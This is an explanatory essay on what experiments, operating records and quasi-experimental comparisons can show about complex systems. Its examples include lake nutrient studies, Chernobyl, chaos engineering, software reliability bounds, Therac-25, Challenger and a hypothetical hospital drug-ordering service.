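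The record rules out the large improvement that someone paying to remove nitrogen would want. A moderate decline in algae could have gone undetected, because the yearly averages varied from 1,502 to 39,000 milligrams per cubic metre. The lowest year, 1996, followed a separate experiment in which pike ate all the minnows, which had been eating the water fleas. The water fleas then multiplied and grazed down the algae. Chlorophyll, another measure of algae, tended to be higher when the researchers added more nitrogen. Schindler and colleagues explain that algae with plenty of nitrogen contain more chlorophyll for their mass.

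### What the small containers missed

Tests in small containers had twice misidentified the nutrient that limited the growth of algae. In a bottle test, researchers add nutrients to lake water and measure how much the algae grow over a few hours or days. Such tests first indicated that carbon was the limiting nutrient, and some people cited them as proof that controlling phosphorus would fail. But a lake also absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, which made up the shortage over several years.

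Later tests on bottled water from Lake 227 often indicated a shortage of nitrogen. The tests ended before nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria could take over, and left out the nitrogen that returns from dead algae on the lake bed. In any one year, cyanobacteria took from the air only a small part of the nitrogen the algae needed, but nitrogen built up in the lake over time. Schindler imagines a team running standard bottle tests there in midsummer. The team would find an extreme shortage of nitrogen and recommend cutting the nitrogen supply, although the lake had received no nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years.

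Larger enclosures helped only in part. In Blelham Tarn, an English lake, algae inside an enclosure of 10,000 cubic metres slowly declined because its wall kept out nutrients from the surrounding land. Repeating a bottle test doesn't correct an error caused by a process missing from every bottle. Schindler (1998), in *Replication versus realism*, concluded that small experiments often give "highly replicable, but spurious, answers".

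### One lake, many samples

Lake 226 had only one half with phosphorus and one without. Hurlbert (1984) showed why taking many measurements can't make up for having only one of each. He imagines a field with 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other. An experimenter sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, then counts the beetles in both.

With 30 counts from each half, a standard statistical test will wrongly indicate a significant effect 16% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 300 counts, the error rate rises to about 86%, because more counts make the original difference easier to detect. Similarly, a thousand water samples from Lake 226 could show that its halves differed, but not that phosphorus caused the difference.

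Hurlbert called this mistake pseudoreplication. Of the ecological field experiments he surveyed that used such tests, 48% contained it. He accepted that experiments on systems as large as a lake often cannot be repeated, and that one treated lake may be enough where the effect is large. But he objected to presenting the results with statistical tests that they could not support.

Oksanen replied that getting the scale right must take priority over repetition, since others can repeat an experiment later but nobody can fix one that was too small to address the question. He added that a prediction about all lakes must hold in any lake, so a single lake can test it. This argument works well for refuting general claims. Lake 227 is enough to refute the claim that cutting nitrogen always clears a lake, but it can't establish that controlling phosphorus always works.

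Researchers found other ways to rule out coincidence. In Lake 304 they added phosphorus for two years, withheld it for two years while still adding nitrogen and carbon, then added it again. Algae increased, declined and increased again. An unrelated cause would have had to follow the same schedule. Evidence also comes from ordinary lake management. Schindler lists more than 20 lakes and other waters, including Lake Geneva and Lake Constance, that recovered after people reduced phosphorus.

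These results did not end the dispute over nitrogen. Schindler cites an estimate of €3.1 billion for controlling both nutrients in the Baltic Sea, compared with €0.21 to €0.43 billion for phosphorus alone. He wants proof from whole ecosystems before anyone spends the larger sum.

Shatwell and Köhler responded with a 37-year record of Lake Müggelsee in Germany, where nitrogen inputs fell by 79%. But phosphorus inputs fell too, and Schindler had warned that reducing both at once makes it hard to tell which reduction worked. *Experimental evidence of the role of nitrogen for eutrophication in shallow lakes* (2024) reports that changes in nitrogen had major effects on algae in enclosures over five years. The length of the experiment answers the objection that such tests are too short, but not the objection that they leave out parts of a real lake.

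Both sides may be right about different lakes. Shatwell and Köhler point out that nitrogen from the air can accumulate only if water stays in a lake long enough. Lake 227 takes about four years to replace its water, so its results may not apply to a shallow lake that does so in weeks.

### The turbine test at Chernobyl

In April 1986, engineers at the Chernobyl nuclear power station wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could generate enough electricity to keep cooling pumps running. The trade journal Nuclear Engineering International reports that they had tried this the year before, but the voltage had fallen too quickly, and that they had since developed new voltage regulators. They planned to reduce the reactor to about 30% of full power, disconnect its emergency cooling so that it wouldn't start by accident, and cut off steam to the turbine.

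This account of what followed comes mainly from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Shortly after midnight on 26 April, the reactor's power dropped almost to zero for reasons that investigators could not establish. The operators raised it again, but only to about 6% of full power. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons and so slows the chain reaction, had built up in the core. To compensate, the operators had withdrawn most of the control rods, which also absorb neutrons.

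Water absorbs neutrons better than steam does, so in this type of reactor, the chain reaction sped up when more water boiled, which then boiled still more. Other effects normally outweighed this one, but with few control rods in the core they no longer did. When the test began, four of the eight main pumps slowed down with the turbine, so less water flowed through the core and more of it turned to steam.

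The operators then triggered an emergency shutdown, which should have stopped the reaction. But each main control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons, and there was 1.25 metres of water below the graphite. As the rods came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully, and the reactor exploded before then. About 30 people died within months.

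The IAEA's advisers think the shutdown may have been the decisive factor. Specialists had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983 at Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant with the same type of reactor. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes but made none, apparently because many people believed there would never be a combination of the dangerous conditions, nearly all of which were present during the test.

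Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, denied that it had caused the accident. In *How it was* he argued that the test required no special operating conditions. In Nuclear Engineering International, he added that the flow of water fell by only 10% in 36 seconds, which the automatic controls could handle. If he was right, a shutdown from the same state could have destroyed the reactor on any other night. The IAEA's advisers thought the slowing pumps contributed to the accident, but on both accounts the shutdown, which was the operators' means of stopping the experiment, was dangerous.

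The planners had treated the test as an electrical one. According to the official Soviet report, as cited in Nuclear News, they had written the safety section "in a purely formal way". The operators needed to know how much control the rods still provided, but the computer that calculated this was 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. The previous year's test had not caused an accident, but that was little evidence that a test would be safe with the rods withdrawn and the core full of xenon.

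### Breaking a service on purpose

Netflix, the video streaming company, deliberately causes faults in its service while customers are using it. Its engineers call this chaos engineering. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri and colleagues, 2016) describes how it works. The engineers choose a measure of whether the whole service is healthy, such as how many customers start a video each second. This number follows a regular daily and weekly pattern, so a sudden drop is easy to see. They predict that the number will stay normal despite a particular fault, then cause the fault and check.

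One program, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen virtual servers. It runs only during working hours, when engineers are available to fix anything that breaks. Other exercises cause requests between parts of the service to fail, or simulate the loss of a region of data centres to check that other regions can serve its customers.

Netflix can take this risk because it has many interchangeable servers, and losing one should make no difference. If something goes wrong, engineers can end the experiment and send customers back to working servers within minutes, and the usual harm is that someone can't watch a film. The company later built a system that randomly assigns a small share of customers to a group with a deliberate fault or a group without it, and stops the experiment automatically if too many customers have trouble. Netflix can therefore compare thousands of customers, whereas the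 lake researchers had only two halves of a lake. The groups still share some equipment, so a fault in one can slow down the other.

The method is best at finding faults that stop a service from working. The number of videos started would not reveal that the service had charged customers twice. Similarly, the number of completed orders in the hospital might look normal even if a patient had received a double dose of blood thinner. Engineers also choose which faults to cause, so they can miss faults nobody has thought of.

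### When a full test is ruled out

President Reagan's 1983 proposal to defend the United States against nuclear missiles became the Strategic Defense Initiative. David Parnas, a software engineer, joined a panel advising on its computing but resigned in 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the system's software.

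Parnas reasoned that large programs become dependable only after people have used them and corrected the mistakes they found. A missile defence would get no such period of use, because only a real attack could create the conditions it had to handle. Its designers would not know what weapons and decoys the enemy would use, and a simulation could include only those they had imagined. The battle would be over in minutes, too quickly for anyone to repair the program. Parnas concluded that nobody could know beforehand that the system would work, though he did not claim that it was certain to fail.

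Supporters had two main replies. The Eastport Study Group, which also advised the programme, proposed a loose network of battle stations that could work largely on their own, so that engineers could test a few stations and infer how the whole network would perform. Others pointed to the American telephone network, which was huge and worked reliably although nobody had ever tested it whole.

The Eastport proposal resembles the way chip designers divide a chip into modules, and it has the same weakness, because the inference holds only if the stations don't affect one another much. Parnas objected that they would have to share information to track missiles and recognise decoys. The comparison with telephones is weaker still, because millions of people used that network every day while engineers corrected its faults, and no enemy was trying to defeat it. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment,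 which advised the US Congress, judged that such a defence had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The United States never built the system as proposed, so that judgement was never tested.

American nuclear weapons are a different case, because the United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear test explosions, the last in September 1992. Since then its weapons laboratories have taken sample weapons apart to look for signs of ageing and tested their non-nuclear parts. They also use ordinary explosives to compress small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists combine these results in computer simulations, which they check against records of the old explosions. Each year the laboratory directors report whether they need a full nuclear test to resolve any problem.

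Their method compares a margin with an uncertainty. In a two-stage weapon, the explosion of the first stage must be strong enough to set off the second. Suppose this takes a strength of at least 5 units and the simulations predict 8, so the margin is 3. If the prediction could be wrong by 1.5 units, the margin is twice the uncertainty, and the scientists can be fairly confident. If ageing lowered the prediction to 6, the margin would be 1, less than the uncertainty, and they could no longer rely on the weapon.

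The calculation is only as reliable as its estimate of uncertainty. Scientists have adjusted their simulations to match the old tests, so agreement with those tests is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of a new one would be. The simulations also become less reliable as old materials decay and replacement parts differ from the originals. The laboratories can reduce this risk by keeping weapons close to the designs they once exploded, but Parnas's missile defence had no tested design to stay close to.

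### What made the successful experiments possible

The lake researchers and Netflix could both tolerate a bad result. The lakes were remote, and the people running the experiments had permission to damage them. *Spatial and temporal trends in the fate of silver nanoparticles*, a study of a later experiment in Lake 222, notes that research in the area depends on special federal and provincial laws. Netflix experimented on its own service and usually risked only a small part of it at a time.

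The Ontario and Netflix experiments were also reversible. The lakes recovered when researchers stopped adding phosphorus, and Netflix could return customers to healthy servers. At Chernobyl, the operators relied on a shutdown system that some specialists already knew could make matters worse. Anyone planning an experiment on a live system should therefore first test the means of stopping it, under the conditions the system will be in during the experiment.

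The lake researchers and Netflix could also detect the effects they were looking for. Phosphorus changed the lakes so much that a few comparisons were enough, though researchers had to keep measuring for years. Netflix looked for smaller effects, but it had many customers to compare and saw the results within minutes.

The hospital could meet these requirements for some questions. It could disconnect the drug-interaction checker on a quiet morning, with extra pharmacists checking every order by hand, and see whether staff notice and switch to the backup procedure, which they should have practised beforehand. It could also send orders for invented patients through a crowded pharmacy queue. But it can't deliberately expose real patients to double doses, and it would learn little from a few mornings of experiments about an error that occurs once in 100,000 orders. It has to estimate the rate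 of such errors from its record of real orders.

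## How much does a record without failures prove?

Suppose the ordering service has handled 400,000 orders in a year, and no patient has received a double dose of blood thinner. Engineers count failures over an amount of use they call the exposure, which here is 400,000 orders.

Let p be the probability that any one order leads to a double dose, and assume that the orders don't affect one another. Each order avoids a double dose with probability 1 − p, so n orders in a row all avoid one with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 in 100,000, the hospital would have had only a 2% chance of completing 400,000 orders without a double dose, so it can be fairly confident that p is lower. If p were 1 in a million, the chance would have been 67%, so the record gives no reason to doubt that value of p.

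Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. To find the value of p at which a clean record has a 5% chance, we solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np = 3 and

p = 3/n.

A record of n trials without failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For the hospital, with 400,000 trials, the limit is about 1 in 133,000.

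At that rate, next year's 400,000 orders would include three double doses on average. A clean record of any length can't rule out, at 95% confidence, an average of three failures over the next period of equal length. At 99% confidence, the average is 4.6. If the hospital had seen one double dose, the 95% limit on the rate would have been 4.7/n.

### A billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, we count hours of operation instead of trials. If the system fails at a rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failure is e^(−λt), and the same steps give an upper limit of 3/t on λ.

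In civil aviation, the usual target for a critical function is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is less extreme than it sounds. If a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies for 30 years, a critical system that fails at that rate has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

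Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target would take three billion hours of running without failure, or about 340,000 years. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, puts the flying time of the world's jet airliners at 50 million hours a year. Even if all of them carried the same system, the demonstration would take 60 years.

Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They asked how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as the target above.

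| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that such equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Testing faster than real time helps when a system receives inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day needs only about 16 months of testing to reach the same standard, because each test covers a day of service. But a flight-control computer reads its inputs at least ten times a second, so each test covers at most a tenth of a second of flight.

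*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the bound to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

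Showing that the cars are better takes much longer, because the company has to distinguish two similar rates. The last row of the table gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without failure to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
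| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

By 2015 Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves without a death. That record could rule out only death rates more than about 200 times the rate for human drivers. Crashes and injuries are common enough to measure, and companies have since used them to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. But a low crash rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, since fatal crashes may have different causes from minor ones.

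### Why repairs don't shorten the wait

Testers normally repair each fault they find and continue testing, and failures become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends the curve to estimate how often the repaired program will fail.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair. On the fitted curve, each repair made failures about four times rarer. A flight computer reading ten inputs a second would need a failure probability below 2.8 × 10^−15 per input, which the curve reaches after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would appear only once in about 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Across the six programs in the experiment, the estimated time to find the last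 bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that a curve fitted to six bugs holds for the next 17.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in a real command and control system. After its 40th failure, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units, and the system had run for 22 times that long to reach that point. After the 130th failure, the estimated average was 1,054 units, and the system had run for 70 times that long. They explain that the faults that cause the most frequent failures appear first. Each later repair takes longer to reach and removes a smaller part of the remaining risk.

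According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in Edward Adams's 1984 data on large IBM systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A customer with one machine would probably never encounter any particular one of these faults. But a program containing 500 of them would fail about once every ten years, and repairing any one would barely change that rate.

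A repair can also introduce a new fault. Adams's data suggested that, after a long history of repairs, the next one was as likely to make a large program worse as better. Growth models mostly do not account for this possibility. A cautious tester would have to run the program for a long time after each repair to show that the repair had done no harm.

### Why spare versions don't multiply

Engineers make reliable hardware from less reliable parts by duplicating them. They can apply the same idea to software by having three teams each write a version of a program and letting the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, any given pair fails together on one input in a million million. There are three pairs, so the majority is wrong with probability of about 3 × 10^−12. Testers could then establish the failure probability of each version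 separately and multiply these to find how often pairs fail together.

Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities is valid only if the versions fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on about 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers confirmed this.

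Systems built by separate teams can fail together because people make similar mistakes. This can happen even if the teams have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one medication order in 1,000 is difficult, and each of three drug checkers independently misjudges one in ten of the difficult orders and none of the rest. Each checker then fails on one order in 10,000. A given pair of checkers will both misjudge one in 100 of the difficult orders, which is one in 100,000 of all orders. That is 1,000 times the rate of one in 100 million found by multiplying their overall failure rates.

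Testing may not reveal that versions of a program fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, two of which fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Testers who took this as proof of independence would calculate a failure rate for the combined system of 3 × 10^−8 per hour, about 300 times too low. To show that joint failures are as rare as required, they would have to observe the combined system for as long as any other system with the same requirement.

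In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using separately developed versions of a program brings some increase in reliability over a single version. But nobody can calculate the size of that increase by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

### Will the record continue?

The 3/n bound puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but an operator may care more about how long the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini addressed this with Bayesian statistics, in which a probability measures how strongly someone believes something. The observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it based on the record.

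An observer who knows almost nothing about a system might treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible. At rate λ, the probability of t hours without failure is e^(−λt), so after t hours without failure the observer's belief in each rate is proportional to e^(−λt). Multiplying by t makes the total belief equal to 1, which gives t × e^(−λt).

The probability of surviving a further s hours at a known rate is e^(−λs). The observer doesn't know the rate, so they average over all the possible ones, weighting each by how strongly they believe in it:

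∫ t e^(−λt) × e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s),

where the integral runs over all rates from zero upwards. If s equals t, the answer is 1/2. Thus t hours without failure give an even chance of surviving t more.

After a year without failures, this observer gives the system a 50% chance of another such year and a 9% chance of ten more. They can be 95% sure only that it will run without failure for the next 19 days. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, they would need to have already seen it do so for a billion hours.

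The prior is pessimistic, since under it a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour is just as plausible as one between zero and one. Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is unrealistic, so they also considered an observer with some confidence in the developers. In one of their examples, this observer sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test. The test added only four percentage points, so nearly all the final confidence came from what the observer already believed.

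### What other evidence adds

An observer may have good reason for a favourable prior if, for instance, the developers have built similar products that never failed. In *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, Littlewood and Wright (1995) imagined three earlier products that had each handled ten million demands without failure, and asked whether a fourth from the same family would do the same.

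For most of the priors they tried, the earlier products alone gave the new one a 75% chance. Ten million demands on the new product without a failure gave 94% to 96%, and the two kinds of evidence together gave 98% to 99%. These figures are above 50% because the priors made very low failure rates more plausible than the flat prior did. The earlier products' record helps, but it can't replace a record for the new product. The model also depends on the products being similar, and nobody has a good way to measure the similarity of software.

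An operating record can support more useful predictions when it is combined with evidence that the program contains no relevant faults at all. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) cites work that takes this approach. The predictions are still conservative, because the observer states only the beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else.

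Suppose engineers think there is a 50% chance that a reactor's shutdown program is free of dangerous faults, but make no claim about how often it would fail if it had any. The program has just passed n tests. If a faulty program failed often, it would probably have failed already, and if it failed extremely rarely, it would probably pass the next n tests too. In the worst case, the failure rate is between these extremes and gives a faulty program a 41% chance of passing n tests. Even then, the engineers can be 83% confident that the program will pass n more, compared with 50% for the observer who knew almost nothing. If they had started out 90% sure that the program was free of dangerous faults, the worst-case figure would be 97%.

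This is a real gain, but it depends on how well the engineers can justify their initial odds. A mathematical proof that a program meets its specification is strong evidence, although the specification may omit something that matters in practice. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, regret that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

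Bishop bases a different argument on what happens after a failure. Each time a fault causes a failure somewhere in a fleet, engineers have a chance to find and repair the fault. If they succeed one time in ten, the fault will cause ten failures on average before it is gone. If only one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, because pilots or backup systems cope with the rest, the fault can be expected to cause 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet.

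This result doesn't depend on the failure rate, provided the fleet is grounded until each attempted repair is complete. If it keeps flying and repairs take three months, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021. Bishop's fleet would fly about 16 million hours in five years, so this comes to 1.3 accidents per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion without repairs.

The calculation assumes one dangerous fault, but nobody knows the actual number, and the expected number of accidents grows in proportion to it. The calculation also averages the risk over many years, although the first passengers would bear more of it than later ones. Bishop acknowledges that regulators did not accept such arguments at the time, and suggests using them to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults.

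In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that their original argument still held. Requirements had become even harder to demonstrate. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier plant, Sizewell B. Cheaper computing allowed many more simulated tests, but as tests increase, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation is accurate and whether the testers can recognise a wrong answer. The lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. Littlewood and Strigini rejected a common reading of their work, that no one can ever demonstrate a rate below about 1 in 10,000 or 100,000.

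### When the record doesn't apply

The bound depends on four assumptions. The record must come from the same system that people will use in future. The operational profile, meaning how often each condition occurs in actual use, must stay the same. Someone must have noticed any failure that occurred. And the trials must be independent.

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, violated the first assumption. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed its history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine's makers reused software from earlier machines, including the Therac-20, which also had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. They left these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. Between 1985 and 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and several died. The Therac-20 turned out to contain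 one of the same software faults, but there it had only blown fuses, so the earlier safety record was evidence about the software and the interlocks together.

An update raises the same difficulty. If the hospital's supplier replaces the language model, the 400,000 orders are a record of the service as it was before the change.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in June 1996, violated the second assumption. It reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but that clean record was no evidence of how the software would behave at Ariane 5's higher horizontal speed. At that speed, one number grew too large for the space the program had reserved for it, and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same program and had already shut down for the same reason.

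Even a small change in the operational profile can raise the failure rate well above the limit the record supports. Suppose one order in 1,000 next year is of a kind the hospital has never handled, while the rest are like last year's. The record supports a limit of 1 in 133,000 on the failure rate for familiar orders, but no limit for the new kind. If the service got every new order wrong, the overall rate would be slightly above 1 in 1,000. A record of four million familiar orders would barely change that figure.

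The third assumption, that someone noticed every failure, depends on what people count as a failure. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights hot gas damaged the rings, which the design was not supposed to allow. Each shuttle came home, and managers gradually accepted the damage as normal. On 28 January 1986, a joint failed on *Challenger* and seven astronauts died. The earlier flights were also a poor guide because they had all launched in warmer weather.

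The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, argued that the seal damage on earlier flights was a sign that something was wrong, and that nobody could infer safety from it. He reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, the 24 earlier flights without a loss could rule out only loss rates above about 1 in 8.

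The damaged O-rings were near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people judge such events. Participants, some of whom worked for NASA, assessed the manager of an imaginary spacecraft project, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. They rated the manager about as highly when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had threatened it, and much lower when the mission failed. In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover despite a risk of bad weather. Those who learned that the rover had survived similar risks before were more willing to drive.

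When a fault causes no harm, that is some evidence that the system can tolerate it, but it takes many such cases to establish much. Suppose nurses at the hospital caught ten double doses last year, just before giving them. No patient was harmed, so a record of injuries would include none of these errors. But ten catches out of ten show, with 95% confidence, only that nurses miss fewer than about one in four such errors. The service has produced a double dose once in every 40,000 orders, and the nurses are the only reason that nobody has been hurt. If the hospital counted only injuries, it would have no reason to examine the pharmacy queue, but recording the catches allows it to repair the queue before an accident.

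The fourth assumption fails when many trials share a cause. The queue fault can occur only when the queue is long. If the queue was long enough on only 20 days last year, and the fault either appears throughout such a day or not at all, the hospital has 20 relevant trials rather than 400,000. Twenty days without the fault show only that it will appear on fewer than about one in seven such days.

### Proven in use

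Engineers sometimes call a component "proven in use" when they rely on its operating record to justify using it in a safety-critical system. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, included a short annex on such arguments. Ladkin and Littlewood thought the annex's advice was sparse and sometimes misleading, and they set out what a valid claim requires.

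Their example is a company that wants to use an existing operating system in a safety-critical product. The product must fail less than once in ten million hours, which takes 30 million clean hours to show with 95% confidence. The company has logs of about 100 million. It seems to have three times the evidence it needs, but the calculation is valid only if several conditions hold:

- The software starts each use from a known state, so that its response depends only on the inputs during that use.
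- The probability of failure stays constant over time.
- Someone detects every failure, including any that another failure hides.
- Inputs in the new use have the same distribution as those in the record.
- Nothing missing from the record, such as a feature of the surroundings, affects the result.

An operating system usually fails the first and fourth conditions. It accumulates information from startup to shutdown, so a single trial is everything it receives in between, including when each input arrives. A sequence that long will almost certainly never occur again. The 100 million hours may therefore contain few trials, none of them similar enough to the next for the calculation to apply.

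Two further cases show how a difference can go unnoticed. Some software switches into a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's record of normal operation wouldn't include that combination, but if the customer's equipment occasionally produces it, the software will stop doing its job. In the second case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Years of records from places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

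Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs must have exactly the same distribution as in the record. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, similarly pointed out that RAND's figures hold only if the cars meet the same range of conditions as human drivers, equally often. Taken literally, the requirement would make almost every record useless, since no two years are identical. A more workable approach is to quantify the difference. If no input in the record becomes more than twice as common, the upper limit on the rate of failures from those inputs at most doubles. Inputs that the record doesn't contain need separate evidence.

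Some systems can meet the conditions well enough. Certain nuclear protection systems start from the same state each time, respond to a short series of measurements and then reset. To show with 95% confidence that such a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers need 30,000 successful trials with realistic inputs. At one trial a minute, that takes three weeks. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let plant designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of design because it leaves engineers less to prove about the software.

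A system may be safe even if testing can establish only a weak bound on its failure rate. Bishop supposes that testing can show only that each critical aircraft system fails less than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems on every airliner, there could be up to 500,000 fatal accidents a year within that limit. Airliners actually have about 40 accidents a year from all causes. Their systems are far more reliable than testing beforehand could have shown, and people learned this only by flying them.

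The hospital's record can support a modest claim of the same kind. If staff check every order for double doses, the service and its patients change little, and the year included enough busy days, the hospital can reasonably expect no more than a few double doses next year. To learn whether patients are safer than before, it needs to compare this record with one from the old way of ordering.

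## What can comparisons between systems in use establish?

Even when nobody can assign a new system at random, a hospital can learn from others that have adopted it. Suppose some hospitals adopted the ordering service last year and others kept their old method. Auditors count the harmful errors per 10,000 orders in both groups for the year before the change and the year after.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
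|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that adopted the service | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Hospitals that did not | 11 | 9 | −2 |

To credit the service with any of this, someone has to estimate how many errors the adopters would have made in the second year without it. Nobody can observe that number, and the main quasi-experimental designs differ in how they estimate it.

### Four designs

A before-and-after comparison assumes that the adopters would have stayed at their old rate of 12 without the service, so it attributes the fall of 4 to the service. The second row of the table makes that assumption hard to believe, because errors also fell where nobody installed anything.

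An interrupted time series uses many measurements instead of two. The analyst fits a line to the months before adoption, extends it, and looks for a jump or a change of slope at the adoption date. Suppose the adopters' error rate fell by a third of an error every month for two years. The first year would average 12 and the second 8, even if the service did nothing. The two averages would not reveal this trend, but the 24 monthly figures would show a steady decline with no change at adoption. The design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at that date. It works best when a change is abrupt and takes effect quickly. If the service spreads from ward to ward over a year, there may be no visible step.

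Difference-in-differences uses the hospitals that did not adopt. The analyst subtracts their change from the adopters' change:

(8 − 12) − (9 − 11) = −4 + 2 = −2.

The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 2 errors per 10,000 orders, not 4. The calculation assumes that without the service the adopters' rate would have fallen by 2, as it did elsewhere, and reached 10. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. The two groups need not start at the same level, so it doesn't matter if the adopters always have sicker patients, or if a national safety campaign affects both groups equally. Analysts can check whether the groups' rates moved together in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but that can't prove the rates would have kept moving together.

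A cut-off design (regression discontinuity) is possible when a rule decides who receives the change. Suppose a health ministry pays for the service only in hospitals that had more than 10 errors per 10,000 orders last year. Those hospitals had higher error rates to begin with, so comparing them with all the others would be unfair. But a hospital at 10.1 differs from one at 9.9 by little more than luck. If later error rates are clearly lower just above the cut-off than just below it, the service is the likely reason. This assumes that no hospital adjusted its count to land on the side it wanted, and that no other policy uses the same cut-off. The estimate applies only to hospitals near the cut-off, and there may be few of them.

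All four designs work only if there are enough errors to compare. If each group in the table handled a million orders a year, the estimated fall of 2 would have a 95% margin of about 1.2 either way. With 100,000 orders a year, the margin would be 3.9, so the service might have had no effect or even done harm. Both margins are calculated as if orders were independent. But whole hospitals have good and bad years, so the real uncertainty is larger when each group has only a few hospitals. Counting more orders from the same hospitals can't remove this extra uncertainty, just as more water samples couldn't make up for having only one treated lake.

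### What else could produce the 2

Suppose the adopters hired extra ward pharmacists in the month the service started, and these pharmacists caught two errors in every 10,000 orders. The trend seen elsewhere would account for the adopters' fall from 12 to 10, and the pharmacists for the fall from 10 to 8, so the service would have had no effect. Campbell and Stanley call this threat "history", meaning events other than the change between the two measurements. It is especially serious for large systems, because an organisation that installs one usually retrains its staff and rearranges their work in the same months.

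Hospitals also choose whether to adopt new software. Those with money and energetic managers may buy it first, and they may have been improving faster than the others anyway. Difference-in-differences accounts for a constant gap between adopters and other hospitals, but not for one that would have widened without the software.

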